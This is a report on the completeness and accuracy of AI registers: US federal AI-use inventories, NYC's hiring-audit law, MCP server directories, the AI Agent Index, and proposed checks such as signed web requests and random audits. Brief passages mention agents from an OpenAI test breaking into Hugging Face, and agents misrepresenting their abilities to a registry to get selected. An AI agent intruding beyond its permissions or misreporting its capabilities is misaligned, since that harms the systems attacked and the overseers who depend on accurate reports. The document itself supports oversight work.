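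The inventory's dates give a rough idea of how much the first list missed. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022. Of the 126 uses active in June 2025, 84 had started since June 2022, so 42 were older. The first list therefore covered at most 10 of those 42, or 24%. Some of the other 32 may have been exempt from publication, as about half of the 2025 uses were. If half of the 42 were exempt, the list covered at most about 48% of the rest. Changes in the definition of AI also account for some late entries. In 2023, for example, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, but in 2024 they did not.

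Some entries were added very late. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool that looks for employees who might misuse the agency's systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. One entry combined a tool that translates old computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about the code. Another covered a system for choosing tax returns to audit, which the IRS built for research and later used in two more business units. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could assess the risks of each. The IRS replied that the tools or units in each case had a common goal. The same disagreement would arise if a company ran one agent in three departments.

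Staff cuts made the inventory worse. The team that maintained it lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, suspended its quality reviews and began to accept entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials preferred a partial entry to none. This was reasonable, since staff can ask about a system once they know it exists, but it works only if somebody later completes the entry.

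The second agency was the Small Business Administration (SBA), which published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026), the SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but officials believed that they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. The agency's technology office had not asked other offices whether they used AI. In 2024 it asked them and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. The SBA said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but none appeared, and officials could not explain why. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions.

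The SBA published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026. All seven entries had operational dates in 2025, although officials told GAO that the uses were still in early development and had no end users yet. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general found that a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the inventory (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

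Annual agency inventories also fall behind quickly. In August 2026 the FBI's head of AI said that the bureau had 139 approved uses, while its January inventory had listed 50 (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). The ratio of the two, 36%, doesn't measure the inventory's coverage, because the bureau had approved some of the uses since January and agencies may withhold sensitive ones from publication. A spokesperson said that the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

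### Filled fields with little in them

The Homeland Security inventory of January 2026 did better in GAO's next check. GAO reported in February that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. But GAO checked only whether the information was there, and some of it was of little use. For example, the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, gives no error rate or monitoring results. Its answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established".

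Other fields read "in-progress". An automatic check for blanks would accept both answers, and a company could fill in an agent registry the same way. A field that asks for a number or a test date is harder to fill with an uninformative answer.

DHS updated its AI inventory in mid-2026, more than two months after OMB's deadline of 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Immigration officers had been using an AI translation tool since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. DHS also removed an entry for a system that sorted travellers' questions, without explanation. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS listed internally but withheld from the public without formal justification.

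### Rating one's own risk

The Dutch court's most important finding for agent registries is that government organisations have an incentive to rate their AI systems as low-risk. A lower rating avoids the extra conditions that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. It can also avoid registration, because Dutch ministries had promised to register only high-risk systems at a minimum. The Dutch government confirmed to parliament in November 2024 that each organisation is responsible for rating its own systems. There was no government-wide method, and organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. They rated most of them as minimal risk.

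An incentive does not prove that the ratings were wrong, and many of the systems only transcribed speech or processed documents. But a rating that was too low would be hard to detect. Suppose a government has 100 AI systems, of which 20 are high-risk and belong on a register. If organisations rate eight of the 20 too low, the register will have 12 entries. An auditor who checks all 12 will find every rating correct, though the register covers only 60% of the systems it should. To find the other eight, the auditor would have to examine the 88 systems that are not on the register.

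The US inventories are more helpful here because agencies also list low-risk uses. In 2024, a use needed extra safeguards if it controlled or significantly influenced decisions affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, the test became whether the AI's output was "the principal basis" for the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies had put roughly 207 of them in the higher-risk group in 2024, and 175 of those stayed there. The other 32 moved down, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, while only eight uses moved up.

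The new rules use a narrower test, which explains some of this. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. That may be true, but it is an easy reason to give, because an official usually approves what the AI recommends. The SBA's managers similarly said their missing fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed.

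Lowering a rating can also remove information from the public record. In its 2026 update, DHS reclassified an identity-checking tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. It also moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, in which most safeguards are optional, and deleted those answers too. However, it raised the rating of a screening tool used by airport security.

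Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required details about safeguards.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make private companies disclose their use of AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. The city keeps no central list of the audits.

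In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers who organised the search found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that these figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company can tell whether it uses such a tool or whether the tool falls under the law.

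The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers that use identical software. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

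An employer that posted no report may have no tool covered by the law, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that it is exempt. Some employers were probably hiding bad results. Several auditors said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then not posted it. US regulators treat results below a certain level as a warning sign of discrimination. Almost all the posted results were above that level, although people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below it.

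Not disclosing can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. The reporting rule from the economics of self-reporting would predict nondisclosure even more strongly, because the chance of getting caught was tiny.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that took hundreds of hours to collect. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. It also requires the date when the employer began using the tool,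 which was missing from 86% of the audits. Some auditors had tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, so the results gave no information about the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Because one company can account for several violations, these figures don't show what share of the 32 companies may have broken the law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city had chosen the companies from lists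 of employers that had already published an audit. Its review therefore could not have found an employer that published nothing.

The city depended on complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of them never reached the responsible department. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but with so few complaints getting through, it would have seen little evidence even if violations were common. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why there were so few complaints or to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

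A follow-up audit in August 2026 found that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies use and relied on the agencies to report it, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

### Sorting the causes

Most of the omissions fit one of the four causes of under-reporting:

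| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Did not know of the system or the duty | The IRS did not know that ID.me used AI. The SBA did not ask most of its offices. |
| Misread the definition | IRS investigators were unsure about commercial tools. Agencies listed things that were not AI. |
| Let the record go out of date | The IRS listed one tool more than two years late. DHS listed a translation tool as undeployed for months after officers began using it. |
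| Concealed | Some New York employers paid for an audit and did not post it. |

Lowered risk ratings could fall under the second or fourth cause, depending on whether the operator believed the rating. The SBA's failure to publish its 2024 list fits none of the causes, because the agency had the information but lost track of the task when staff left.

This evidence probably overstates how often entries are missing for innocent reasons. GAO mostly learned why an entry was missing by asking the officials who had left it out, and few officials will tell an auditor that they were hiding something. The New York researchers learned of concealment because they also heard from auditors who had seen the reports that their clients did not post.

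### Public bodies and private operators

Federal agencies and Dutch ministries have less reason to hide AI systems than many private operators do. They do not lose customers by listing a system, they can lawfully keep sensitive uses off the public lists, and they have officials whose job includes the inventory. They still missed many of their systems. A small company would also struggle to find AI inside the software it buys, with fewer people to look for it, and it might leave systems out to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. For these reasons, a registry of private agents would be less complete than the government lists.

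There are also reasons to expect private operators to report more completely than the agencies in these audits did. The agencies faced no fines for an incomplete inventory, and the IRS lost most of its inventory team partway through. A private operator that risked a large fine, or needed to register to access online shops, would have a stronger motive to file. Large companies may also keep better records of their software than the SBA did, because they pay for it per user or by usage.

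New York is the only case here involving private companies, and its law had fines but hardly any enforcement. Employers could also decide for themselves whether the law applied. New York's 5% figure cannot be used as a coverage rate, but the confirmed cases of unposted audits are a type of omission that the federal audits did not find. The government lists are therefore probably an optimistic guide to a registry of private agents that depends on self-declared scope and weak enforcement. They are a weaker guide to a registry with serious penalties and outside checks, because no government has yet tried that for AI.

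## Missing, dead and outdated entries in public directories of agents and their tools

Public software directories are easier to check than government AI inventories, whose auditors often had to ask officials what was missing and why. Anyone can download a directory's entries and try to run the software they describe. Several researchers have done this with directories of servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. These directories list tools, not agents, but they are the closest large working example of an agent registry, because publishers describe their own software, many publishers are individuals, and the software can change at any time while its entry stays the same.

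### How MCP and its directories work

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as searching a company's invoices or booking a meeting. When an agent's software connects to a server, the two programs first agree on a version of the protocol, a step called the handshake. The agent's software then requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. The AI model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result.

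Some MCP servers are packages that people install on their own computers. Others run on the publisher's machines, and agents reach them over the internet. Publishers can list both kinds in the official MCP Registry. Independent directories include MCP.so, Smithery and PulseMCP.

Listing is voluntary, so a publisher who leaves a server out breaks no rule. The measurements are therefore better evidence of whether entries are correct and current than of how many are missing.

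### What counted as a valid entry

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected entries from six directories between 26 July and 12 September 2025 and merged the duplicates. They classed 8,656 of 17,630 entries, or 49%, as valid. Their detailed table instead gives 8,401 of 17,313, also about half, and they don't explain the difference.

An automatic filter examined the repository behind each server, meaning the online folder that holds its source code. It rejected four kinds:

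- placeholders with only a first upload and an empty description file
- copies of another project with no changes of their own
- unmodified templates
- projects that nobody had changed for more than 12 months

The filter also flagged projects with fewer than five source files or no documentation for review.

An entry therefore counts as "valid" if it points to something that looks like a real software project. Guo and colleagues checked a sample of 500 entries by hand and found that the filter was 93.5% accurate in detecting invalid servers. They did not run the servers or compare the descriptions with what the servers did.

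The 12-month rule is harder to interpret. MCP was less than ten months old when collection ended, so a project untouched for a year could not have contained an MCP server. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, although the rule should have removed them. The finding that about half the entries were valid is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

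The share of listed servers that were valid ranged from 26% in the MCP Market directory to 75% in Cursor.directory. Of the 8,060 valid servers found across the six directories, MCP.so listed about 90%, Smithery 32% and Cursor.directory 15%. These percentages are a crude measure of coverage, and true coverage was lower because the total excludes valid servers that none of the six listed.

### Servers that do not start

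A project can look real and still not work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested this on the official registry, which listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers that run on the user's own computer and that publishers distribute through npm, a large public library of software packages. A program launched each server once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords:

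| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Did not start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed a password or other credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Allowing for sampling error, about 33% to 42% of these 7,258 servers would fail to start, or roughly 2,400 to 3,100. Some of them may not be dead, because the failure may have been temporary or the server may need settings that the test did not supply.

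Afsar also ran the test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, and 16 of them (67%) started. The sample is small, but it makes sense that well-known servers would start more often. Researchers who study only popular servers are therefore likely to overestimate how many servers in a directory work.

The result does not cover servers that run on the publisher's machines, which made up about half of the registry. The evidence on those is thinner. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 150 servers listed on Smithery and succeeded with 56 (37%). The sample combined the 50 most used servers with two groups of less popular ones, so the percentage does not apply to all of Smithery. The date of the test is also unclear.

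Dead entries build up because publishers rarely remove them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the official registry made between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Of the 19,099 servers in at least one copy, only 133 were missing from the last. A publisher who abandons a server gains little by withdrawing its entry. An operator who stops using an AI agent would have equally little reason to update a register, unless keeping the entry had some drawback.

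### Information the registry never asks for

Kraishan (2026) collected the whole official registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. The registry listed 21,643 servers, with 72,606 records of their versions. A record can include a description, the package's location, the server's web address and the publication date. No record included the server's tool definitions, because the registry's form has no field for them.

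Suppose a publisher describes a server as "Connects your agent to your calendar". Its only tool reads appointments at first, but a later version adds a tool that deletes them. If the publisher leaves the description unchanged, an auditor would still find the entry complete and true by the registry's rules, even though it omits what a user would most want to know. The US pathogen programme had the same problem when its form had no field for failed inactivation. Publishers also have little room for detail, since Bharti reports that the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters.

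Kraishan tried to recover the missing information from the servers' source code. About 79% of the servers (17,190) linked to a GitHub repository, but 15% of those links (2,548) were dead. Kraishan retrieved files from 13,051 repositories and extracted tool definitions from about a third of them (4,238). An outsider relying on source code could therefore identify the tools of only a minority of the listed servers.

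Querying a running server is a more direct way to find out what tools it offers. The 195 servers that started in Afsar's test returned definitions for 2,766 tools, and none had a serious formatting error. MCP lets publishers label each tool, for example to show whether it only reads data or can delete it. These labels are optional, and 58.8% of the tools had none. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled all of their tools and 122 labelled none. This suggests that publishers reliably supply the information other software needs to work, but often leave out optional details.

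### How fast entries and servers change

Bharti found that publishers seldom rewrite their descriptions. Of the servers in the registry on a given day, 3.3% had a different description within 30 days and 6.9% within 89 days. Afsar quotes 8.6% from the same study as the share that ever rewrote a description, but that figure does not appear in Bharti's revised paper. About 75% of servers did not change in any field during the period, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

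Entries that are rarely rewritten may still be out of date. Bharti compared each entry with earlier copies of the same entry, not with the server, so an accurate description and a neglected one both count as unchanged. In 861 descriptions, the publisher stated how many tools the server offered. Publishers changed that number 265 times, raising it 248 times. Servers evidently tend to gain tools, so some of the unchanged numbers may now be too low, but nobody has checked how many.

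Bharti also shows how easy it is to miscalculate the speed at which a register goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each change affected a different entry at random, the share changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 36%

The measured share was 11.9%, about a third of that, because the same few publishers kept making changes. New entries also changed more often than old ones. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow from their first week, the rate fell from 20.2 changes a day per 1,000 servers to 6.9 by the tenth week. If agents followed the same pattern, operators would need to update an entry most often soon after filing it.

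Kraishan found that 4,547 servers, about 21% of the whole registry, had changed their description, package or web address between versions. This is close to the 25% that Bharti found to have changed in some way, though the match is only approximate because the two periods differ, and Kraishan's records go back to September 2025. Kraishan also reports a higher rate of 51%, but that is the share of only the 8,900 servers with more than one published version.

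Servers can disappear much faster than their descriptions change. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched for MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. On 21 July, 464 servers responded correctly, but three days later 193 of them (41.6%) did not.

Padilla drew on 11 sources, including internet scans and records of website security certificates, so the 41.6% figure is not the error rate of any directory. Some of the missing servers were probably only offline for a while, since developers often run them on laptops or as short-lived tests. The figure also comes from a single three-day interval. At that rate, only about two of the 464 servers would be left after a month. More likely, the group combined many short-lived servers with others that last. Still, a directory entry for a short-lived agent could easily be outdated within days.

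Copies of a registry can also fall behind. Bharti runs a commercial service that assesses MCP servers from their registry descriptions. In July 2026, 747 of its 18,543 current assessments, or 4%, were based on text that publishers had replaced. About half of those were out of date from the start, because the service had read an old copy of the registry. Bharti has not released the data behind these figures, so nobody else can check them.

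### Why the totals differ

The counts of MCP servers vary so widely that they can seem to describe different things, and to some extent they do:

| Source | Date | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | July to September 2025 | Entries in six directories, duplicates merged | 17,630 or 17,313 |
| Bharti | 30 April 2026 | Active servers in the official registry | 3,510 |
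| Afsar | 14 July 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 16,548 |
| Bharti | 28 July 2026 | Active servers in the official registry | 18,966 |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 21,643 |
| Afsar | 22 August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 |

The 2026 figures are consistent given their dates. Between Afsar's two counts, the registry grew by about 195 servers a day. At that rate, it would have reached Kraishan's total around 9 August.

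Duplicates explain another part of the variation in the counts. Before merging, the six directories that Guo and colleagues studied had 48,106 entries, nearly three times the final total. An audit by Li and Gao, which Bharti cites, covered 67,057 servers in six registries in June and July 2025. The number of separate servers would be smaller if some appeared in several registries. Counting Kraishan's version records instead of servers would give 72,606.

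These dates also allow a rough estimate of the official registry's coverage. Padilla cites a search by the internet-scanning company Censys on 1 May 2026 that returned about 21,000 MCP servers. The registry had listed 3,510 active servers the day before. If every search result was a separate working server, the registry covered at most 17% of them, and probably less, since many registered servers run only on users' computers. But Padilla's own scans in July confirmed only about 640 servers, so many of the Censys results may not be working servers.

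### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, 20 of which can use MCP servers. The researchers got 95 candidates from AI research tools, compared them with existing lists and discussed them with two experts on Chinese products.

To qualify, an agent had to pursue broad goals with limited supervision, use tools to change things outside the conversation, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills. The researchers left out specialised agents, such as those that only analyse legal documents. The agent needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed one of several safety commitments.

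Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public documents, websites and demonstrations. At least one colleague reviewed each field, and the researchers settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) by discussion.

The researchers found no public information for 227 fields, or 17%. Most of these gaps were in the eight safety fields, which were blank in 135 of 240 cases (56%), compared with about 8% for the other fields. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. For 16 agents, they found no clear statement of how the agent treats websites that try to block automated visitors.

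Agents for businesses had the highest share of blank safety fields (66%) and chat assistants the lowest (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. A blank does not prove that a developer did no testing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find nothing and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The same distinction would be useful on an official form, where an empty box could mean either.

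Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entry on 12 December 2025 and gave it until 11 January to suggest corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems with 33 fields each, and 36% of developers replied. Staufer and colleagues think the rate fell because the first edition included many agents from university research groups, which were more willing to answer. Only nine fields stayed the same between the two editions, so it is hard to tell whether developers have become more open.

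Staufer and colleagues list several limitations of their work. Because they relied on public information, they may have missed companies' internal tests and safety practices. They read sources only in English and Mandarin, so they may have understated the openness of developers who publish in other languages. They also did not test how the agents behaved, so a false claim on a developer's website could have passed into the Index unnoticed.

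### Self-filed and researcher-compiled lists

The MCP registry and the Index both lack information, but only the Index shows readers what is missing. This is partly because the people who fill them in know different things. A publisher knows exactly which tools a server has but usually supplies only what the registry's form requires. The Index's researchers can ask 45 questions about an agent but can answer them only with what its developer has chosen to publish.

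The error rates for Afsar and the Index cannot be compared directly. Afsar tried to run the servers and found some that did not start, but nobody has tested the Index's entries against the agents themselves. The Index's 2.7% discrepancy rate measures how consistently its researchers read the same public sources, not how often those sources were right.

The Index has no entries for abandoned prototypes because people screened every candidate, but such careful screening takes a lot of work, and the official MCP Registry had about 800 times as many entries in August 2026 as the Index has agents. The Index describes its agents as of a fixed date. Its website accepts corrections, but the researchers must process them, whereas an MCP publisher can update an entry on the day a server changes. Most publishers don't do this, so self-filing has less of an advantage in practice.

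Neither kind of list covers agents that companies run only for themselves. The Index excludes them, and MCP directories list tools that publishers want others to find. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test, so they would not have appeared on either.

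## Ways to check a register of AI agents

Auditors and researchers checked factories' reports against air monitors, customs data and other agencies' lists. They could check a register of AI agents against the records of companies such as those that supply the agents' models, rent them computers, handle their payments or run the websites they visit. These companies already keep many of these records for billing or security, but each sees only some agents.

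### Reports from suppliers

The company that supplies an agent's model has the customer's name, payment details and a log of requests. It can also tell roughly which customers run agents, because an agent's software sends the model a list of tools it may use and then returns the tools' results, often many times in a row without a person typing.

A registry could check its entries against model companies' records, much as Denmark checks tax returns against employers' reports. Danish taxpayers declared almost all the income that their employers also reported. Operators would enter their account numbers on the register. Each month the model company would send the registry a list of accounts whose requests look like an agent's, and a computer would pick out those missing from the register. This would find operators who had never heard of the duty to register, companies that had forgotten an old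 agent, and anyone who deliberately left an agent off the register but ran it from an account in their own name.

The match would be much weaker within a single account, because a company could run 500 agents through it and one register entry would still be enough to match. Many businesses also buy agents from a software firm that buys model access in bulk. The model company knows only the software firm, which would have to report its own customers. Sometimes the model company runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A report from OpenAI would have been another self-report, and the independent evidence was on Hugging Face's servers.

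Cloud hosts could help find agents that use downloadable models on rented machines. A host knows who rents each machine and for how long, but it normally doesn't look at the software, so it can't easily tell an agent from other software, such as a weather model. Its records could narrow a search to customers who rent AI chips around the clock and have no entry in the register. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest a stricter rule: an agent might have to show an ID before it rents AI chips or opens a bank account. An unregistered agent then couldn't buy from a seller that follows the rule.

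Payment firms usually have the most reliable names, because banks must establish who their customers are. Their reports would suit the register in the AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that shop for people. The reports would miss agents that spend nothing, and a purchase an agent makes with its owner's saved card may look like the owner's own. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary payments could turn to cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity check.

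### Signed visits to websites

Websites log their visitors, but a program can easily give a false name. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, proposed a protocol called Web Bot Auth to solve this. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key.

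The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted the protocol as a working group draft on 1 September 2026, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The working group is behind schedule, since its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for submitting a finished specification. Companies have started to use the protocol anyway. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents studied by Staufer and colleagues that signed its requests. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it was signing requests, and Google started in June. Meta began to sign some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October, but a researcher at the security firm DataDome still saw relatively few signed requests.

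An auditor could ask large websites for the key addresses in their logs and compare them with those on the register. This would reveal agents that sign their requests but have no entry, and agents that are still active after their operators reported retiring them.

According to the IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the message. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon its address and set up another, which the draft doesn't try to prevent because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A signature doesn't prove that the visitor is an AI either, since an ordinary script can use an agent's identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

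Unsigned requests are a bigger gap. Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. The working group's charter excludes traffic between agents and methods for telling unsigned bots from people. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services and businesses that agents working inside a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer.

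Many people can also share one signed agent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Cloudflare now offers its customers a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a website block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The code does not tell the website who owns the account.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes supplementing the signature with a "card" in which each operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A website could check the rate against its own logs, but it would mostly have to take the operator's word for the purpose.

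### Searching an organisation's own network

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have organisations look for agents themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, its standards would explain how to verify who built and runs each agent using "verifiable identity and provenance — not just a vendor's word". Provenance is a record of where software came from, who built it and who has changed it since. If the builder signs the agent's files, the organisation can confirm that nobody has altered them. But it must still rely on the vendor's description of what the agent does, unless someone tests the agent or reads its logs. Axios reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, which an auditor could compare with the permissions in an agent's entry.

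Search software could check the inventory against connections from the office network to model companies, programs installed on staff computers, and access keys the organisation has issued. This should reveal many agents that employees have switched on without approval or that arrived in a software update. It would probably miss an agent on an employee's own phone, or one on a supplier's servers, like the AI that ID.me used for the IRS without officials' knowledge. It might also count an employee's chat with a model as an agent.

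The operator runs these searches, so they can help it find agents it didn't know about but don't stop it from hiding agents. The Coors case also suggests that companies will avoid searching if regulators can fine them for what they find. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and could profit from the new standards.

### Entries that a computer writes

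Staff forget to update records, but a computer can update them automatically. If a company gives agents access to its systems only through a central directory, the directory could open an entry when it issues an agent's access keys, record the agent's owner and permissions, and close the entry when it withdraws the keys. Singh and colleagues describe Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which combines a company's directory of agents with rules on what they may access. An automatic system of this kind helped the US pathogen programme reduce the number of people working with lapsed clearances.

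*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulated healthcare organisations with different levels of control over their agents. A full set of controls, including a registry and withdrawing access keys from retired agents, produced 56% to 63% fewer incidents than no controls. This is weak evidence because the researchers assumed the probabilities of incidents and detection.

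A directory can record an agent's permissions, tools and last activity, but it can't reliably show the agent's purpose or how much harm it could do. A register could collect some of this information directly, for example by requesting each MCP server's list of tools every night. But an agent that uses an employee's login would not appear in the directory as an agent, and a company could hide an agent by running it outside the directory.

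*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype register that makes entries easier to check. A publisher submits a file listing the agent's abilities, permissions and components. The register checks the file's format and stores it under a code calculated from its contents, so anyone can detect a later change. Publishers can attach test results with enough detail for others to repeat the tests. A log that allows additions but no deletions records when an agent becomes active, outdated, retired or revoked.

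Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only whether the system could find the right agent for a task, using eight agents and 24 queries. The best search of the agents' descriptions put the right agent first 83% of the time and took 0.6 seconds. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it was right 74% of the time and took 101 seconds. With only 24 queries, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Interviews are also a form of self-reporting, and the researchers noticed that agents could misrepresent their abilities to get selected.

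### Linking an agent to a person or a machine

Hadfield and colleagues present a scheme from a workshop of 25 researchers, company staff and regulators in August 2026. An operator would register its agent with an independent registry, which would link the agent to a legally responsible person or company and issue a pseudonymous identifier. Businesses that dealt with the agent would see only the identifier, which would work like a car's number plate. If the agent caused harm, the registry could disclose the responsible person or company through a legal process.

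The scheme could start without a new law, but businesses could ignore the identifiers, and agents without one could still operate wherever nobody asked for one. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify how the registry would confirm that the named person exists and has agreed to be responsible. If the registry relied on the operator's statement, its most important field would be self-reported.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes linking identities to hardware. In the two highest tiers, each identity needs its own physical security device, such as the security chip in many computers, so someone who wanted 10,000 false identities would need 10,000 devices. A lower tier accepts agents that have only software.

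Drake's system would make it expensive to flood a register with false entries, but it would not measure how many agents exist, because one computer with one chip can run hundreds of them. It also doesn't require a human operator, so a website could know that it was dealing with the same agent as last month without knowing whom to sue. Nobody, including a regulator, could delete or revoke an identity, whereas the FTC could remove a provider from its register under the AI AGENT Act.

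The proposals are at very different stages:

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What it links the agent to |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | In use at several large companies; the standard is an IETF working group draft | A web address that publishes a key |
| Hashed User ID | Available to Cloudflare's customers | An account that shares the agent |
| Entra Agent ID | Commercial product | The company's own directory |
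| Stop Rogue AI Act inventories | Bill in Congress | The organisation whose network the agent is on |
| Signature Agent Card | Draft | The operator's own description |
| Hardware identities (Drake) | One person's draft at the IETF, with a demonstration website | A physical device, in the top tiers |
| AgentHub | Research prototype | A file from the publisher |
| Pseudonymous identifiers (Hadfield and colleagues) | Proposal | A legal person, through an independent registry |

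None of the schemes now in use gives a regulator the name of the person responsible for an agent.

### Random audits

An auditor can measure correctness by choosing entries at random and comparing each one with its agent. The auditor would check the agent's permissions, look at its logs and ask it to use its tools. If about 10% of entries are wrong, a sample of 385 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, however large the register is.

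To measure coverage, the auditor has to choose operators from another list, such as the country's register of companies. Suppose inspectors search 500 randomly chosen companies and find 60 agents, of which 24 are registered. Coverage would be about 40%. The estimate would be rough because a few companies might run most of the agents, and it would exclude agents run by individuals, who are not on the company register.

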